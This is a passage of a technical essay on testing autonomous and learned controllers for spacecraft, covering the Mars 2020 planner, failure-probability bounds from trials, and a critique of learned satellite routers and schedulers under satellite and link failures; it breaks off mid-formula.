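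If an anomaly led to a software correction, the tester repeated the case that had exposed the anomaly. For each new version of the flight software, the team reran a large part of the earlier procedures and compared the results with the old ones. This is regression testing, and it works best when the same inputs always give the same schedule, because any difference then comes from the change in the software. Repeatability also helps after launch, when the team can use a tool that reruns the planner's code on the ground from the conditions recorded on Mars and shows every step of the decision. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) explains that the ground scheduler uses the same core algorithm as the one on the rover, so operators can also use it to predict what the rover may do with a plan.

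The engineers also left out a method for predicting how long each replanning would take. It would have let the rover waste less time, but they decided that the gain didn't justify the extra code and testing. They proved that the planner always finishes, by showing that every part of the algorithm does a bounded amount of work.

The testing did not include a formal series of random simulations, because some 500 Martian days of real operations provided better test data. Reich and Chien add that such simulations would have been critical at landing, when there were no operations data yet. The operator of a new satellite fleet also starts without such data.

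### What carries over to a learned controller

A program can check a finished schedule regardless of what produced it. When a learned scheduler on the ground proposes the next day's activities, the program can calculate the battery charge, stored data and wheel speeds for the whole day and reject the schedule if any of them crosses a limit. NASA's Carruthers mission puts its learned scheduler's output through two stages of checks.

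A policy that responds on board takes the satellite's state and returns a mode for only the next six minutes, so there is no finished schedule to check. A program can block an image if the battery is already low, but to check whether the satellite will have enough charge for the next pass through the Earth's shadow, it would also have to predict the policy's later choices. Engineers can simulate those choices, but the satellite will make the same ones only while its readings match the simulated ones. The Mars planner also replans often, about 16 times a Martian day on average, but each time it produces a complete schedule that a program or a person can inspect.

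Reviewers also have no domain model to read. They can review the reward and the simulator, and would notice an error such as imaging that uses no power. But a correct reward doesn't guarantee that the policy has learned to respect a limit. Defect rates from past software are also less useful. Chien quotes a rate of 0.1 remaining defects per thousand lines for the space shuttle's highly verified software. At that rate, the Mars planner, with about 56,000 lines, would have flown with five or six defects. Counting the weights in a neural network gives no such estimate.

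The biggest practical difference is in how errors are corrected. When a tester finds a heating error in a conventional planner, an engineer can change the responsible lines and leave the rest alone. To correct a learned policy, engineers usually change the reward or the simulator and train again, which can alter every weight. The new policy may handle the heating case properly but behave differently in many others, so it needs the whole set of tests again. Comparing its outputs with stored ones is also less helpful, because many of the differences will be harmless. Each test therefore needs an explicit pass condition, such as a minimum battery charge, that applies to any version.

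Testing in stages carries over well to learned planners. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) describes how engineers prepared a neural-network controller for a flight test. Besides thousands of simpler tests, they ran ten with the processor in the loop and eight with the hardware in the loop. The processor tests revealed that the controller sent commands too often for the spacecraft to settle between manoeuvres, and that the calculation of its pointing commands contained an error. Finding these problems did not require methods specific to neural networks.

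Randomness is a poor way to tell learned controllers from conventional ones. Simulated annealing, a conventional method for making schedules, starts from some schedule and changes it at random. It keeps every improvement. If a change makes the schedule worse by an amount Δ, it still keeps the change with probability

e^(−Δ/T)

where the "temperature" T falls during the search, so that the method explores widely at first and later accepts almost nothing but improvements. The result is a fixed schedule that anyone can check, but another run may give a different one. The Remote Agent's planner also made some choices at random, and its testers tried three values of the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices. A frozen policy that always takes its most probable action is deterministic, by contrast, even though its training was random. "Classical" and "deterministic"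 are therefore different properties, and a tester needs to know whether a controller draws random numbers in operation, during its preparation or not at all.

### How many clean trials are enough

If nobody can inspect the rules or the plan, the evidence has to come largely from trials. Suppose a policy fails in each trial with an unknown probability p, and the trials are independent. The probability that n trials all succeed is

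(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 300 clean trials, a tester can claim a failure probability below 1 per cent. Claiming a probability below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total, with no further failure.

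Even a limit of one failure in 10,000 trials is not especially strict for a fleet. If a trial covers three orbits, or four and a half hours, then 500 satellites complete about 2,700 such periods a day, and the fleet would have a failure about every four days. Whether this matters depends on what counts as a failure, because an empty battery is more serious than an overfull memory.

Thirty thousand trials are feasible in software, where at one second each they take a little over eight hours. The same trials on a single hardware testbed running at normal speed would take about 15 years. Judging the results can take more work than running the trials. Smith and colleagues spent 5.6 work-weeks on each round of just under 300 test cases. Running the cases and the checking programs took 0.1 work-weeks, and most of the rest went into updating the tests and reading the output. With 30,000 trials,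 a program has to do nearly all the judging.

The formula also requires that the trials represent the conditions the controller will face. A deterministic planner gives the same result each time it runs the same case, so 30,000 repetitions provide evidence about only that case. Engineers have to draw the starting charge, the targets and the failures at random, in the proportions they expect in orbit. The Remote Agent's testers instead chose cases to cover many situations. This helps find defects but doesn't bound the failure rate, and Smith and colleagues admit that they had no objective measure of the planner's reliability.

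Flight experience provides evidence of reliability slowly. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that the Mars planner had completed 10,688 scheduling cycles by 25 September 2025, and that no anomaly had forced the operators to return to the old method. If every cycle were an independent trial, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of such an anomaly would be about 1 in 3,600 per cycle. But cycles on the same day share the same weather and battery, and the software changed during the period. Treating each of the 656 Martian days as one trial gives a bound of about 1 in 220 per day.

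### Why training runs need repeating

The bound of 3/n applies to the policy that the engineers tested. Training again with the same simulator and reward but a different random seed produces a different policy, because the seed affects the starting weights and the actions that the program tries. The policy learns from the situations those actions lead to, so small early differences can grow. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated running body ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups differed so much that they looked like results from two different algorithms.

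More test runs can't remove this variation. Suppose k training runs each give a policy, and engineers test each policy m times. If σ_T is the standard deviation between policies and σ_E the standard deviation between test runs of one policy, the variance of the overall average is

σ_T²/k + σ_E²/(k·m)

If the standard deviation is 5 points between trained policies (σ_T) and 20 points between test runs of the same policy (σ_E), testing one policy 10,000 times estimates the training method's average performance with a standard error of 5.0 points. Testing ten policies 100 times each reduces the standard error to 1.7 points with a tenth as many test runs. Engineers can reduce the error due to differences between policies only by training more of them.

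Averages can also hide an occasional bad result. If five training runs all produce acceptable policies, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the chance that a run produces an unacceptable one is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45 per cent. The bound falls below 5 per cent only after 59 runs, all acceptable. Few researchers will do that many when each run takes hours or days.

An operator who flies one frozen policy and never replaces it could test that policy thoroughly and ignore the other seeds. Seed variance matters once the operator retrains or relies on published results for a policy that somebody else trained. If engineers train ten policies and keep the one with the best test score, part of its lead is probably luck, so they need to test it again on new cases.

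### Searching for rare failures

Less than 24 hours after the Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, the part that carried out its plans stopped working because two processes were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that over 300 hours of system testing had not exposed this error, because it required unlikely timing.

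Smith and colleagues described the planner's inputs by 20 parameters and generated two sets of test cases. One set changed a single parameter at a time, and the other covered every pair of the selected values. Together the sets found 88 per cent of the known defects that led to a wrong plan or no plan. They missed a defect, which engineers later found by luck, that depended on the combination of the engine's start-up time, the time until the next navigation images, and the duration of a turn. The team later worked out 25 start times at which the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 cases at and around those times. These cases revealed two more defects.

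That analysis required knowledge of the planner's rules. For a learned policy, engineers can use importance sampling, which makes the simulator produce unusual conditions more often. Suppose a satellite is lost only if three independent faults occur in the same run, each with a probability of 1 per cent. Random sampling produces this combination once in a million runs on average. If engineers raise each probability to 50 per cent, it appears in one run out of eight. To recover the true rate, they give each such run a weight of (0.01/0.5)³, or 8 in a million, and one-eighth of that is one in a million.

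Splitting suits failures that develop gradually. The tester saves the simulator's state whenever a run crosses a threshold and starts many new runs from there. Suppose one run in ten drains the battery below 60 per cent, one in ten of those falls below 40, one in ten of those below 20, and one in ten of those reaches zero, so the overall probability is 1 in 10,000. The tester would expect 0.4 failures in 4,000 ordinary runs, but about 100 in four stages of 1,000 runs with splitting. Multiplying the proportions from the four stages gives the probability. New runs from the same saved state need different random events, or they will all repeat the same history.

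A third approach treats the disturbances as moves in a game against the controller. An optimiser or a reinforcement-learning agent chooses when links drop and which parts fail, and scores higher the closer it brings the satellite to failure. This approach often finds failures quickly, but usually does not estimate their probability unless the tester also records how likely each disturbance was. If the search finds no failures, it may have been too weak to find them. None of these methods can find a failure that the simulator cannot represent.

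### What a fair comparison requires

A test that compares a learned scheduler with a conventional planner under failure has to let the planner replan, with whatever delay the real system would have. For a planner on the ground, that delay includes the wait until the satellite can receive the new plan. Suppose three satellites fail, and the learned scheduler still takes 90 per cent of the planned images while the conventional planner takes 70 per cent. If the conventional planner kept following a plan made before the failure, the test compared a controller that reacts with one that does not, and replanning might have recovered most of the difference.

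Both controllers also need to be tested on the same failure, occurring at the same moment and with the same battery charge and stored data. This makes the comparison less noisy, because a hard case lowers both scores and most of its effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

The planner and the learned policy also need the same information. A simulator that removes a dead satellite from the planner's map, but not from the policy's choices, gives the planner a perfect fault detector. The policy has the unfair advantage if it receives information that the planner lacks. On a network with known, fixed delays, no learned router can beat Dijkstra's algorithm on delay, because the algorithm already finds the shortest path. A learned router can only win by using information that the algorithm didn't receive, such as how long packets wait in queues at busy satellites. Its advantage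 may then disappear when the tester adds the expected waiting time to each link's delay. The question of whether both sides had the same information arises for Stock and colleagues' comparisons of their learned controllers with classical methods.

Computing time is harder to equalise because the methods use it at different stages. A policy takes hours or days to train and then milliseconds to produce each decision, whereas a planner needs no training but may take seconds or minutes for every plan. A sensible limit for both is the time the task allows for each decision. The Mars planner was designed to finish within about 30 seconds on a slow processor, which would be fast enough for a scheduler that acts every six minutes but far too slow for a router that decides separately for each packet. Researchers should also report training time separately and tune the conventional method as much as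 their own.

### Exact methods and their limits

Sampling is unnecessary if a computer can examine every case. Two years before the Remote Agent's flight, Havelund and colleagues analysed part of its code with SPIN, a model checker, which explores all the states a system can reach. It found five errors. One had the same pattern as an error elsewhere in the code that later stopped the spacecraft's software. SPIN took at most 20 seconds to explore up to 200,000 states. Preparing the model took about 12 person-weeks, because the engineers had to reduce some 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model small enough to search.

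A small learned router allows a similar search. For one destination and one arrangement of 500 satellites, a program can follow the largest entries of a frozen Q-table from every satellite and check whether the packet arrives or loops. Repeating this with each satellite removed in turn takes about 250,000 checks, with every pair removed about 62 million, and with every combination of five removed over 10¹⁴. Exhaustive search becomes impractical much sooner for a neural scheduler. If the scheduler reads eleven quantities and the program divides each into only ten levels, there are 10¹¹ states to check.

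Probabilistic model checking adds probabilities to the search. It calculates the exact chance of an outcome in the model, such as an empty battery or a delivered packet, and it can also find the decisions that make the chance as high as possible. Routing is a natural use for it. A contact plan is a timetable of the links that will be available, and a deterministic planner normally treats every entry as certain. Suppose satellite A holds a packet and the plan contains three contacts:

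| Time | Contact | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A to satellite B | 90% |
| 10:10 | A to the ground | 70% |
| 10:20 | B to the ground | 95% |

A planner that looks for the earliest arrival keeps the packet on A and delivers it with a probability of 70 per cent. The exact method works backwards from the end. At 10:20 a packet on B is worth 0.95, and at 10:10 a packet on A is worth 0.70. At 10:00, A can try to pass the packet to B and keep it if the link fails, which gives

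0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.925

The better decision is therefore to try B, although the packet will usually arrive ten minutes later. If A also keeps a copy after a successful transfer, the probability of delivery rises to about 95.7 per cent, because the packet is then lost only if both satellites fail to reach the ground.

Raverta, Fraire and colleagues developed this approach in *Routing in Delay-Tolerant Networks under Uncertain Contact Plans* (2021). They modelled the problem as a Markov decision process with several copies of a packet and derived a version for nodes that know only their own situation. They also added the probabilities to a standard routing method for such networks and reported that the modified method delivered up to 25 per cent more.

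The number of states limits which problems can be calculated exactly. With one copy of a packet, a state is the time and the satellite holding it, so 500 satellites and 1,000 time steps give 500,000 states, which an ordinary computer can handle. With four copies, there are about 2.6 billion ways to distribute them among 500 satellites at each time step.

Lasting failures make the model much larger. The example assumes that each contact works or fails independently. If both ground contacts use the same station and it is broken, they fail together, so the model needs a variable for whether the station works. Each such component doubles the number of states. Twenty components multiply it by about a million, and a fleet with 1,000 links that can each stay broken would multiply it by 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Engineers can shrink the model by grouping similar components or ignoring distant ones, but the result is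 then exact only for the smaller model. For the full fleet, they still need sampling, with its 30,000 trials.

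## Learned routers when satellites and links fail

Few published studies have tested a learned router by switching off satellites. Stock and colleagues did so in ConstellAI, the European Space Agency project that produced the Q-table router described earlier. They conclude that their method, Q-routing, keeps forwarding packets after satellites stop responding, whereas Dijkstra's algorithm fails. That conclusion depends on the test's design, in which Dijkstra's algorithm computed its path before the failure and never ran again.

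### How the ConstellAI router learns

The simulator stores the satellites and their links as a graph. The orbits are known, so it can calculate in advance the propagation delay of every link, which is the time the signal takes to travel. Packets also wait in queues. The simulator draws each waiting time at random from a range between a minimum and a maximum. The researchers chose these ranges at random too, though they suggest that an operator could derive them from telemetry. The reward for sending a packet from satellite s to satellite a is

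R(s, a) = −(L_prop + L_queue + L_target)

where L_prop is the propagation delay, L_queue the waiting time, and L_target is −100 for the hop that reaches the destination and 0 for every other hop. Stock and colleagues describe the last term as a large negative reward, but the minus sign in front of the brackets turns it into the arrival bonus mentioned earlier.

Q-learning then updates the table by the rule given earlier, with, for example, a learning rate of 0.05 and a discount of 0.9. Because of the discount, even a fully trained table does not always pick the fastest route. Suppose a packet can take two hops of 40 milliseconds each or four hops of 18. The four-hop route is faster, at 72 milliseconds against 80, but the discount shrinks the arrival bonus by a tenth for every extra hop. The first hop of the two-hop route therefore has a value of 14 and that of the four-hop route only 11,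 so the router takes the slower route.

Each training episode starts a packet at the same source and ends when it reaches the same destination. The program lists the satellites the packet has visited, and if the packet returns to one of them, it can subtract 100 from the reward, update the table again and end the episode. The finished router uses a similar list. At each satellite, it chooses the next hop with the largest table entry, unless that would close a loop, in which case it tries the second-largest, and so on. A ground computer that works out the whole route already has the list, but satellites that each choose a single hop would need to receive it with the packet.

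### Results without failures

Stock and colleagues compared Q-routing with two versions of Dijkstra's algorithm. The plain version minimises propagation delay and does not account for queues. The other version, Dijkstra MQ, also receives the mean waiting time at every satellite. They liken it to a "God mode" and treat it as the theoretical optimum.

The router trained for 15,000, 20,000 or 25,000 episodes, with learning rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. More episodes made the delays more consistent, and a learning rate of 0.05 gave the best balance between speed and stability. Dijkstra MQ consistently had the lowest delays. Q-routing beat plain Dijkstra for some pairs of satellites. A chart shows ten of these pairs, all starting from the same satellite. The gains range from 0.41 to 4.22 milliseconds, and eight of the ten are about one millisecond or less. The chart's delay axis runs from 40 to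 180 milliseconds, so most of the gains are also small relative to the delays.

The researchers chose these pairs because Q-routing performed better on them. A second chart plots Q-routing's extra delay against its extra hops for every pair, on axes that extend to about 300 milliseconds and 14 hops. Some packets evidently took long detours that added far more delay than Q-routing saved on its best pair. The researchers attribute these outliers mainly to insufficient training, but the fitted trend of about one extra hop per 20 milliseconds of extra delay barely changed between 15,000 and 25,000 training episodes.

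Plain Dijkstra also lacks the queueing records that Q-routing learns from, so it is not a fair competitor under the conditions set out earlier, but Dijkstra MQ is a fair one because an operator could calculate its mean waiting times from the same records. In this simulator, no router can do better than Dijkstra MQ on average, because waiting times vary independently around a fixed mean and are unknown when a router chooses a hop. Q-routing would be more useful if queues rose and fell in patterns that a satellite could observe, such as a backlog at its neighbour.

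### A fixed path against a table with alternatives

In the failure test, Stock and colleagues made as many as ten satellites along the computed path unresponsive and measured delay, hops and reward. A path with ten satellites between its two ends needs at least eleven hops, which is more than the average route for any of the ten pairs in the chart of gains. Some of the failures may therefore have affected satellites that the packet would have reached only on a detour.

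Both versions of Dijkstra's algorithm followed the path they had computed beforehand. If one satellite on that path is dead, the packet can't arrive, so their failure results from the test's design and isn't evidence against the algorithm. A Q-table that could use only its first choice would fail in the same way. Q-routing survived because the researchers let it try its other choices, but this made its routes longer. The axes of their charts extend to 25 hops and 600 milliseconds.

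A small example separates the effect of learning from the effect of having alternatives. Satellite A has a packet for satellite E, and B, C and D lie between them. The average delays, including queues, are 20 milliseconds from A to B, 10 from A to C, 30 from A to D, 15 between B and C, 20 from B to E, 70 from C to E, and 30 from D to E. The fastest route is A–B–E, at 40 milliseconds. With a discount of 0.9 and an arrival bonus of 100, a fully trained table has these entries at A:

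- for B, −20 + 0.9 × 80 = 52
- for C, −10 + 0.9 × 57 = 41.3
- for D, −30 + 0.9 × 70 = 33

Now B fails, and its neighbours detect the failure. A sends the packet to its second choice, C. But C's good value came from its link to B, which no longer works. C's next-best entry is A, whose route also relied on B, and the loop check stops C from sending the packet back there. C has to send it directly to E over the slow link.

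| Method | Route after B fails | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Path fixed in advance | A–B | never arrives |
| Q-table, failure not noticed | A–B | never arrives |
| Q-table, failure noticed | A–C–E | 80 ms |
| Dijkstra rerun without B | A–D–E | 60 ms |

The table was correct for the network it was trained on. Its second choice is the second-best first hop when B works, but that can be a poor choice when B has failed. Further training on the damaged network would correct this. With a learning rate of 0.05, about ten more simulated packets sent from A to C would push the entry for C below the one for D. If B and C were not linked, the table's second choice would already have been D, and the router would have matched the rerun.

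A conventional planner can store alternatives too. Running Dijkstra's algorithm outwards from E gives the remaining delay from every satellite, so A can rank its neighbours by total delay: 40 milliseconds through B, 45 through C and 60 through D. The Q-table has the same order and leads to the same detour through C. A can fall back on another neighbour because it stores more than one next hop, whether the table is learned or calculated.

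The ConstellAI simulator also leaves out the congestion that failures can cause, which is a problem for every method. It follows one packet at a time and draws waiting times regardless of traffic. When a busy satellite fails in a real network, its traffic moves to the neighbours and their queues grow, so the detour may become slow or start losing packets.

### What the table holds away from the trained route

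The example assumes that every entry is fully trained. In ConstellAI, an entry keeps its starting value of zero until a training packet uses that hop. Because every episode starts at the same source, training packets often visit satellites near the usual route but rarely or never reach distant ones.

Random exploration gives limited help because it fades during training. The reward scale also affects which neighbours the program tries. With hops of 20 milliseconds, the correct value of the best hop is 80 for a satellite next to the destination, then 52, 26.8, 4.1, −16.3 and −34.7 for satellites one hop further away each time. Untried entries are zero, so five or more hops from the destination, where the correct values are negative, the program prefers untried neighbours to trained ones. This makes training thorough near the source of a long route. Close to the destination, the correct values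 are positive, so the program tests an untried neighbour only when it makes a random move.

A failure near the destination can therefore leave a satellite with entries at or close to zero for several neighbours. Some of these neighbours may be one hop from the destination and others may lead away from it, but the table does not distinguish between them. A typical program breaks such a tie by taking the first neighbour in its list. If the packet then reaches a satellite that training never visited, all the entries there are zero too. The packet wanders, and the loop check only stops it from visiting the same satellite twice. It may still arrive, because a fleet with four links per satellite offers many routes, but the router is searching more or less blindly. This would lengthen routes as failures increase, which is the pattern Stock and colleagues observed, although they don't report the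 entries that would confirm the cause.

Engineers can test for this by counting how often training updated each entry and reporting the detours that relied on rarely updated ones. They can also reduce the problem by starting episodes from random satellites and disabling satellites during training, though both changes need more episodes.

### Backup paths and the delay before a failure is known

Stock and colleagues acknowledge that a deterministic method can store several paths in advance instead of relying on one fixed path. K-best routing, for example, computes the K shortest routes between two satellites. But they argue that storing several paths adds operational overhead and that Q-routing remains attractive where failures are unpredictable.

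They don't measure the overhead of either approach, but by a rough count the Q-table's is larger. Storing three backup routes of ten hops each takes 30 satellite numbers. A Q-table for a fleet of 500 satellites with four neighbours each has 2,000 usable entries, and training it for one source and destination takes at least 15,000 simulated journeys. The reply also leaves out the option of rerunning Dijkstra's algorithm, which needs no stored backups and takes an ordinary computer a few milliseconds on a network of this size.

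The stronger argument for a stored alternative is that a satellite can use it without waiting for the ground. Suppose a satellite forwards 1,000 packets a second to a neighbour and needs 50 milliseconds to detect that the neighbour has gone silent. It loses about 50 packets before it can switch to a stored second choice. If it has to wait five seconds while the ground learns of the failure, computes new routes and uploads them, it loses about 5,000. A Q-table's second choice and a conventional planner's backup offer this advantage equally. A sensible design would use the stored alternative at once and replace it with a recomputed route when one arrives.

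Conventional routers can also react on board. *Link-identified Routing Architecture in Space* (2024) describes three ways to handle a failed link. In the first, satellites periodically check their links and flood any changes through the network. In the second, a satellite that is about to use a failed link recalculates the route without it. In the third, the satellite switches to a detour worked out beforehand. The second and third require neither a network-wide announcement nor learning.

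Designers must also choose how far information about a failure should spread. *Orthodromic Routing and Forwarding for Large Satellite Constellations* (2025) tests a non-learned router that uses only information about the network within a set number of hops. The experiment broke links at random, with probabilities from 0 to 37.5 per cent, and sent packets between random points hundreds of thousands of times. The radius needed to keep packet loss at a given level grew roughly in proportion to the failure probability up to about 25 per cent, and much faster beyond that. SpaceX's reported link uptime of over 99 per cent would put its failure rate far below that level, although the paper calls real failure rates an open question. *Secure and Scalable Rerouting in LEO Satellite Networks* (2025) examines the same trade-off under a harsher, targeted failure. It divides each network into three segments,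 disables every satellite on the borders between them for 300 seconds of a 1,200-second run, and then restores them. It measures undelivered messages, the delay of delivered ones, and, under random failures, how often messages revisit a satellite. A test of a learned router could use the same design.

### Why the delivery ratio matters

The reward chart in ConstellAI's failure test is hard to interpret. Stock and colleagues report that the reward of the Dijkstra methods "drops to zero when failures occur", which they take as a sign that these methods cannot recover. However, the axis runs from −600 to 0 and longer delays give lower rewards, so a lost packet scored at zero would do at least as well as any delivered packet shown. The zeros probably mean that there was no delivery to score, but if a program averaged them with the other results, losing packets would improve the average.

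Suppose two routers each handle 100 packets, and each packet scores minus its delay in milliseconds, or zero if it is lost. The first router delivers all 100 in 120 milliseconds each. The second delivers 60 in 80 milliseconds each and loses 40. Their average scores are −120 and −48, so the second appears better. It still appears better if lost packets are left out, because its average delay is 80 milliseconds against 120. The difference shows in the delivery ratio (packets delivered divided by packets sent), which is 100 per cent for the first router and 60 per cent for the second.

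Stock and colleagues write that Q-routing kept its connectivity "in all cases", which implies a delivery ratio of 100 per cent, but they don't say how many cases there were. By the formula for clean trials, the true loss rate could still be as high as almost 10 per cent after 30 cases without a loss, or 0.1 per cent after 3,000.

Chou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial-Temporal Learning-Based Distributed Routing for Dynamic LEO Satellite Networks*, report both delay and packet loss, and their results show why both are necessary. In one scenario, their neural-network router had an average delay of 220 milliseconds, but that average includes only delivered packets, and 47.5 per cent of packets never arrived. An earlier learned router had a delay of 198 milliseconds and lost almost the same proportion of packets.

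No satellites or links failed in this test. The 45 simulated satellites could together forward about 81,000 packets a second, and 20,000 new packets entered the network every second. If packets need more than about four hops on average, even a perfectly balanced network can't carry that load. A router that already loses half its packets to congestion has no spare capacity to make up for a failed satellite, so the report of a failure test needs to include the traffic load.

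### Failure tests of other learned routers

Most newer learned routers use neural networks instead of a table, so they have no untouched zero entries. For an unfamiliar situation, a network produces a value by generalising from similar ones. That value may be better than a zero, but it can also be wrong without any sign of uncertainty. Soret, Leyva-Mayorga and colleagues (2023) proposed a router in which satellites exchange information only with their neighbours, in *Q-learning for distributed routing in LEO satellite constellations*. Some of the same researchers then used neural networks. *Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Satellite Routing* (Lozano-Cuadra, Soret and colleagues, 2024) reports that without heavy congestion their router performs as well as a shortest-path method with up-to-date information on the whole network.

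They don't expect a frozen network to stay adequate, because policies loaded before launch can stop suiting conditions, for example when satellites fail. They propose that the satellites keep learning in orbit. Each satellite passes its network to the one behind it, which will soon be in nearly the same position, and a central server periodically merges the networks. This may help a fleet adapt to a dead satellite, but it introduces the untested updates mentioned earlier.

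*SKYLINK* (2025) offers evidence on how continued learning copes with a temporary failure. It simulates six days of traffic and cuts the ground links of 3 per cent of the satellites from the third day. All the comparison methods lost more packets during the outage, and one of them, distributed Q-learning, did not return directly to normal when the links came back. Its update rule may explain why. Suppose a router gives its best neighbour a value of 80 and the next-best 52, and each lost packet counts as −100. At a learning rate of 0.05, four losses lower the 80 to about 47, and the router switches to the other neighbour. After the link recovers, the value stays at 47 until the router tries that neighbour again, and a router that always picks the highest value will not do so while the other neighbour's value is higher. A test that ends while the link is still down would miss this problem.

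*SKYLINK* also found that the effect of a failure depends on the kind of link lost. Even when half of all satellites lost every inter-satellite link, the cost rose by less than 10 per cent for every method, because the capacity of the ground links was the bottleneck. ConstellAI's test disabled satellites along a path through space, so it does not cover the failures that had the largest effect in *SKYLINK*.

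*iSatCR* (2026) offers a way to vary the length of outages, which uptime figures leave open. It models each link as switching between a normal and a faulty state. At every time step, a working link fails with probability p and a faulty one recovers with probability q, so that in the long run a link is faulty for a proportion

p / (p + q)

of the time, and an outage lasts 1/q steps on average. With p = 0.1 per cent and q = 9.9 per cent, a link is down 1 per cent of the time, in outages of about ten steps. Making both ten times smaller keeps the 1 per cent but lengthens the average outage to about 100 steps. An engineer who knows only a link's uptime can run both versions and see whether the router's results change. *iSatCR* compares its learned router with a centralized planner that has global information, which is a more demanding baseline than a fixed path.

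The clearest comparison with a planner that accounts for failures comes from outside the satellite field. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Adaptive Routing in Eisenstein-Jacobi Interconnection Topologies* (2026) studies a regular network of the kind that connects processors. It compares a learned router with Dijkstra's algorithm and with a greedy rule that always moves a packet closer to its destination. Depending on the number of faults, the greedy rule failed to deliver 35 to 90 per cent of the time, and the learned router 0 to 9 per cent. The paper describes the learned router as nearly as good as Dijkstra's algorithm, without the need to send fault information throughout the network. At a light load, the learned router's normalised throughput was slightly higher than that of Dijkstra's algorithm, 0.98 against 0.96. The learned router's advantage here is that it needs less information,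 though it occasionally loses packets. This is a much more modest claim than saying it can deliver packets where Dijkstra's algorithm fails.

Many of these routers receive a perfect list of working links. Chou and colleagues use an action mask to remove unavailable neighbours before the router chooses. In the simulator of *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026), satellites likewise choose among the neighbours currently available. In *Joint Geometric and QoS-Aware Routing in Optical LEO Satellite Networks via DRL*, Al-Hababi, Ghanbari and colleagues (2026) also calculate which laser links are reliable enough to use. Vibration makes a laser beam wander, so links must be shorter to stay reliable when vibration increases, and the mask removes those that are too long. Their router's delay stayed within 1 to 2 per cent of that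 of the best route that met the same constraints. The test covers gradual degradation that the router's designers can calculate, but not a laser that stops without warning, because the mask would still list its link as usable.

### A resilience score without failed links

In *Queue-Aware and Resilient Routing in LEO Satellite Networks Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liaq, Tajeri and Hu (2026) train routers with a reward that takes account of resilience, waiting time, progress towards the destination and repeated visits. They simulate 1,584 satellites, arranged like the first group of Starlink satellites, and 200 ground terminals. Each satellite runs a neural network that receives the positions of the satellite, its four neighbours and the destination, how full the neighbours' queues are, and a reliability score between 0 and 1 for each of the satellite's four links.

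For a whole route, the resilience score is

ω₁ · (1 − P_out) + ω₂ · max(1 − q)

P_out is the probability that the signal is too weak on at least one link of the route, q is how full a satellite's queue is, and the weights ω₁ and ω₂ set the importance of the two parts. The second part takes the maximum along the route, so it depends only on the emptiest queue. A route with queues that are 10, 95 and 95 per cent full gets the same score as one with all three at 10 per cent, although a packet on the first route would wait much longer and might be lost. Using the minimum instead would measure the fullest queue, which is the bottleneck.

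The score describes how likely a route is to work, given an assumed model of the links. Liaq and colleagues mention jamming that could disable several satellites or links, and say they aim to avoid failures instead of recovering from them. But they report no test in which they disabled a satellite or a link. Their resilience results give the average score at different traffic levels, and Dijkstra's algorithm scores highest. They attribute this to the algorithm using information about the whole network, whereas each learned router uses information only about its neighbourhood.

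Dijkstra's algorithm also had the lower average delay, at 38.5 milliseconds compared with 49.3 for the learned router. The researchers made the queues large enough to prevent overflow, which favors an algorithm that ignores queues. They expect the learned router to lose fewer packets when queues do overflow, but this comparison doesn't test that.

The learned router's measured advantage is lower computing time. When Dijkstra's algorithm recomputed every route every five seconds, the learned router needed about half as much total decision time. Beyond an interval of about ten seconds, Dijkstra's algorithm needed less time than the learned router, as expected, since doubling the interval halves the number of calculations.

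If a satellite fails at a random moment and the planner learns of it only at the next scheduled calculation, the routes stay wrong for an average of 2.5 seconds with five seconds between calculations, and five seconds with ten. An operator could avoid most of this delay by recomputing whenever a satellite reports a failure, which would add few calculations if failures are rare. The comparison doesn't include that option. It also doesn't show that the learned router would react sooner, because that router can respond to a failed neighbour only after the neighbour's link score or queue reading changes.

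ESA's *ML4MOCS* project is developing learned methods for routing through laser-linked fleets and choosing ground links. It will compare them in simulation with classical optimisation on throughput, delay and resilience. The project passed its critical design review in January 2026, and by April it had a prototype and had started its first experiments. Its results will be more informative about failures than ConstellAI's if the classical planner can recompute its routes and both methods receive information about each failure at the same time.

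## Learned fleet schedulers when satellites or access windows are lost

In ConstellAI, Stock and colleagues also trained a scheduler and tested it by removing access windows. As in their routing test, the conventional method kept following a plan made before the failures. This time they varied the fleet size, and the learned scheduler's advantage shrank as the fleet grew.

### How the ConstellAI scheduler works

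The simulator divides time into slots. A new slot begins whenever any satellite gains or loses sight of a target, a ground station or the Sun, so visibility stays constant within each slot. In every slot, each satellite has four actions: do nothing, take images, downlink, or take images and downlink at once. The solar panels charge the satellite whenever it is in sunlight, so charging is not a separate action.

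Battery charge and memory use are fractions between 0 and 1. At the end of a slot of length τ, the simulator updates them as follows:

battery ← battery + τ · (−B_background − D·B_downlink + S·B_sun)

memory ← memory + τ · (M_telemetry − D·M_downlink + A·M_image)

Each B or M is a rate of change. D is 1 if the satellite downlinks with a station in view, A is 1 if it takes images with a target in view, and S is 1 in sunlight. Each is otherwise 0. Suppose background systems use 0.5 per cent of the battery per minute, the transmitter uses 3 per cent, and sunlight adds 1.5 per cent. A satellite with 12 per cent charge that downlinks for five minutes in sunlight ends with 2 per cent. In the Earth's shadow, the same downlink would need 17.5 per cent, so the battery would run out.

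A single neural network, trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), chooses the actions for the whole fleet. An action mask stops it from selecting an image with no target in view or a downlink with no station in view. The mask does not stop it from draining a battery or overfilling a memory. Those actions stay available, and the reward penalises them. For one satellite, the reward for a permitted action is

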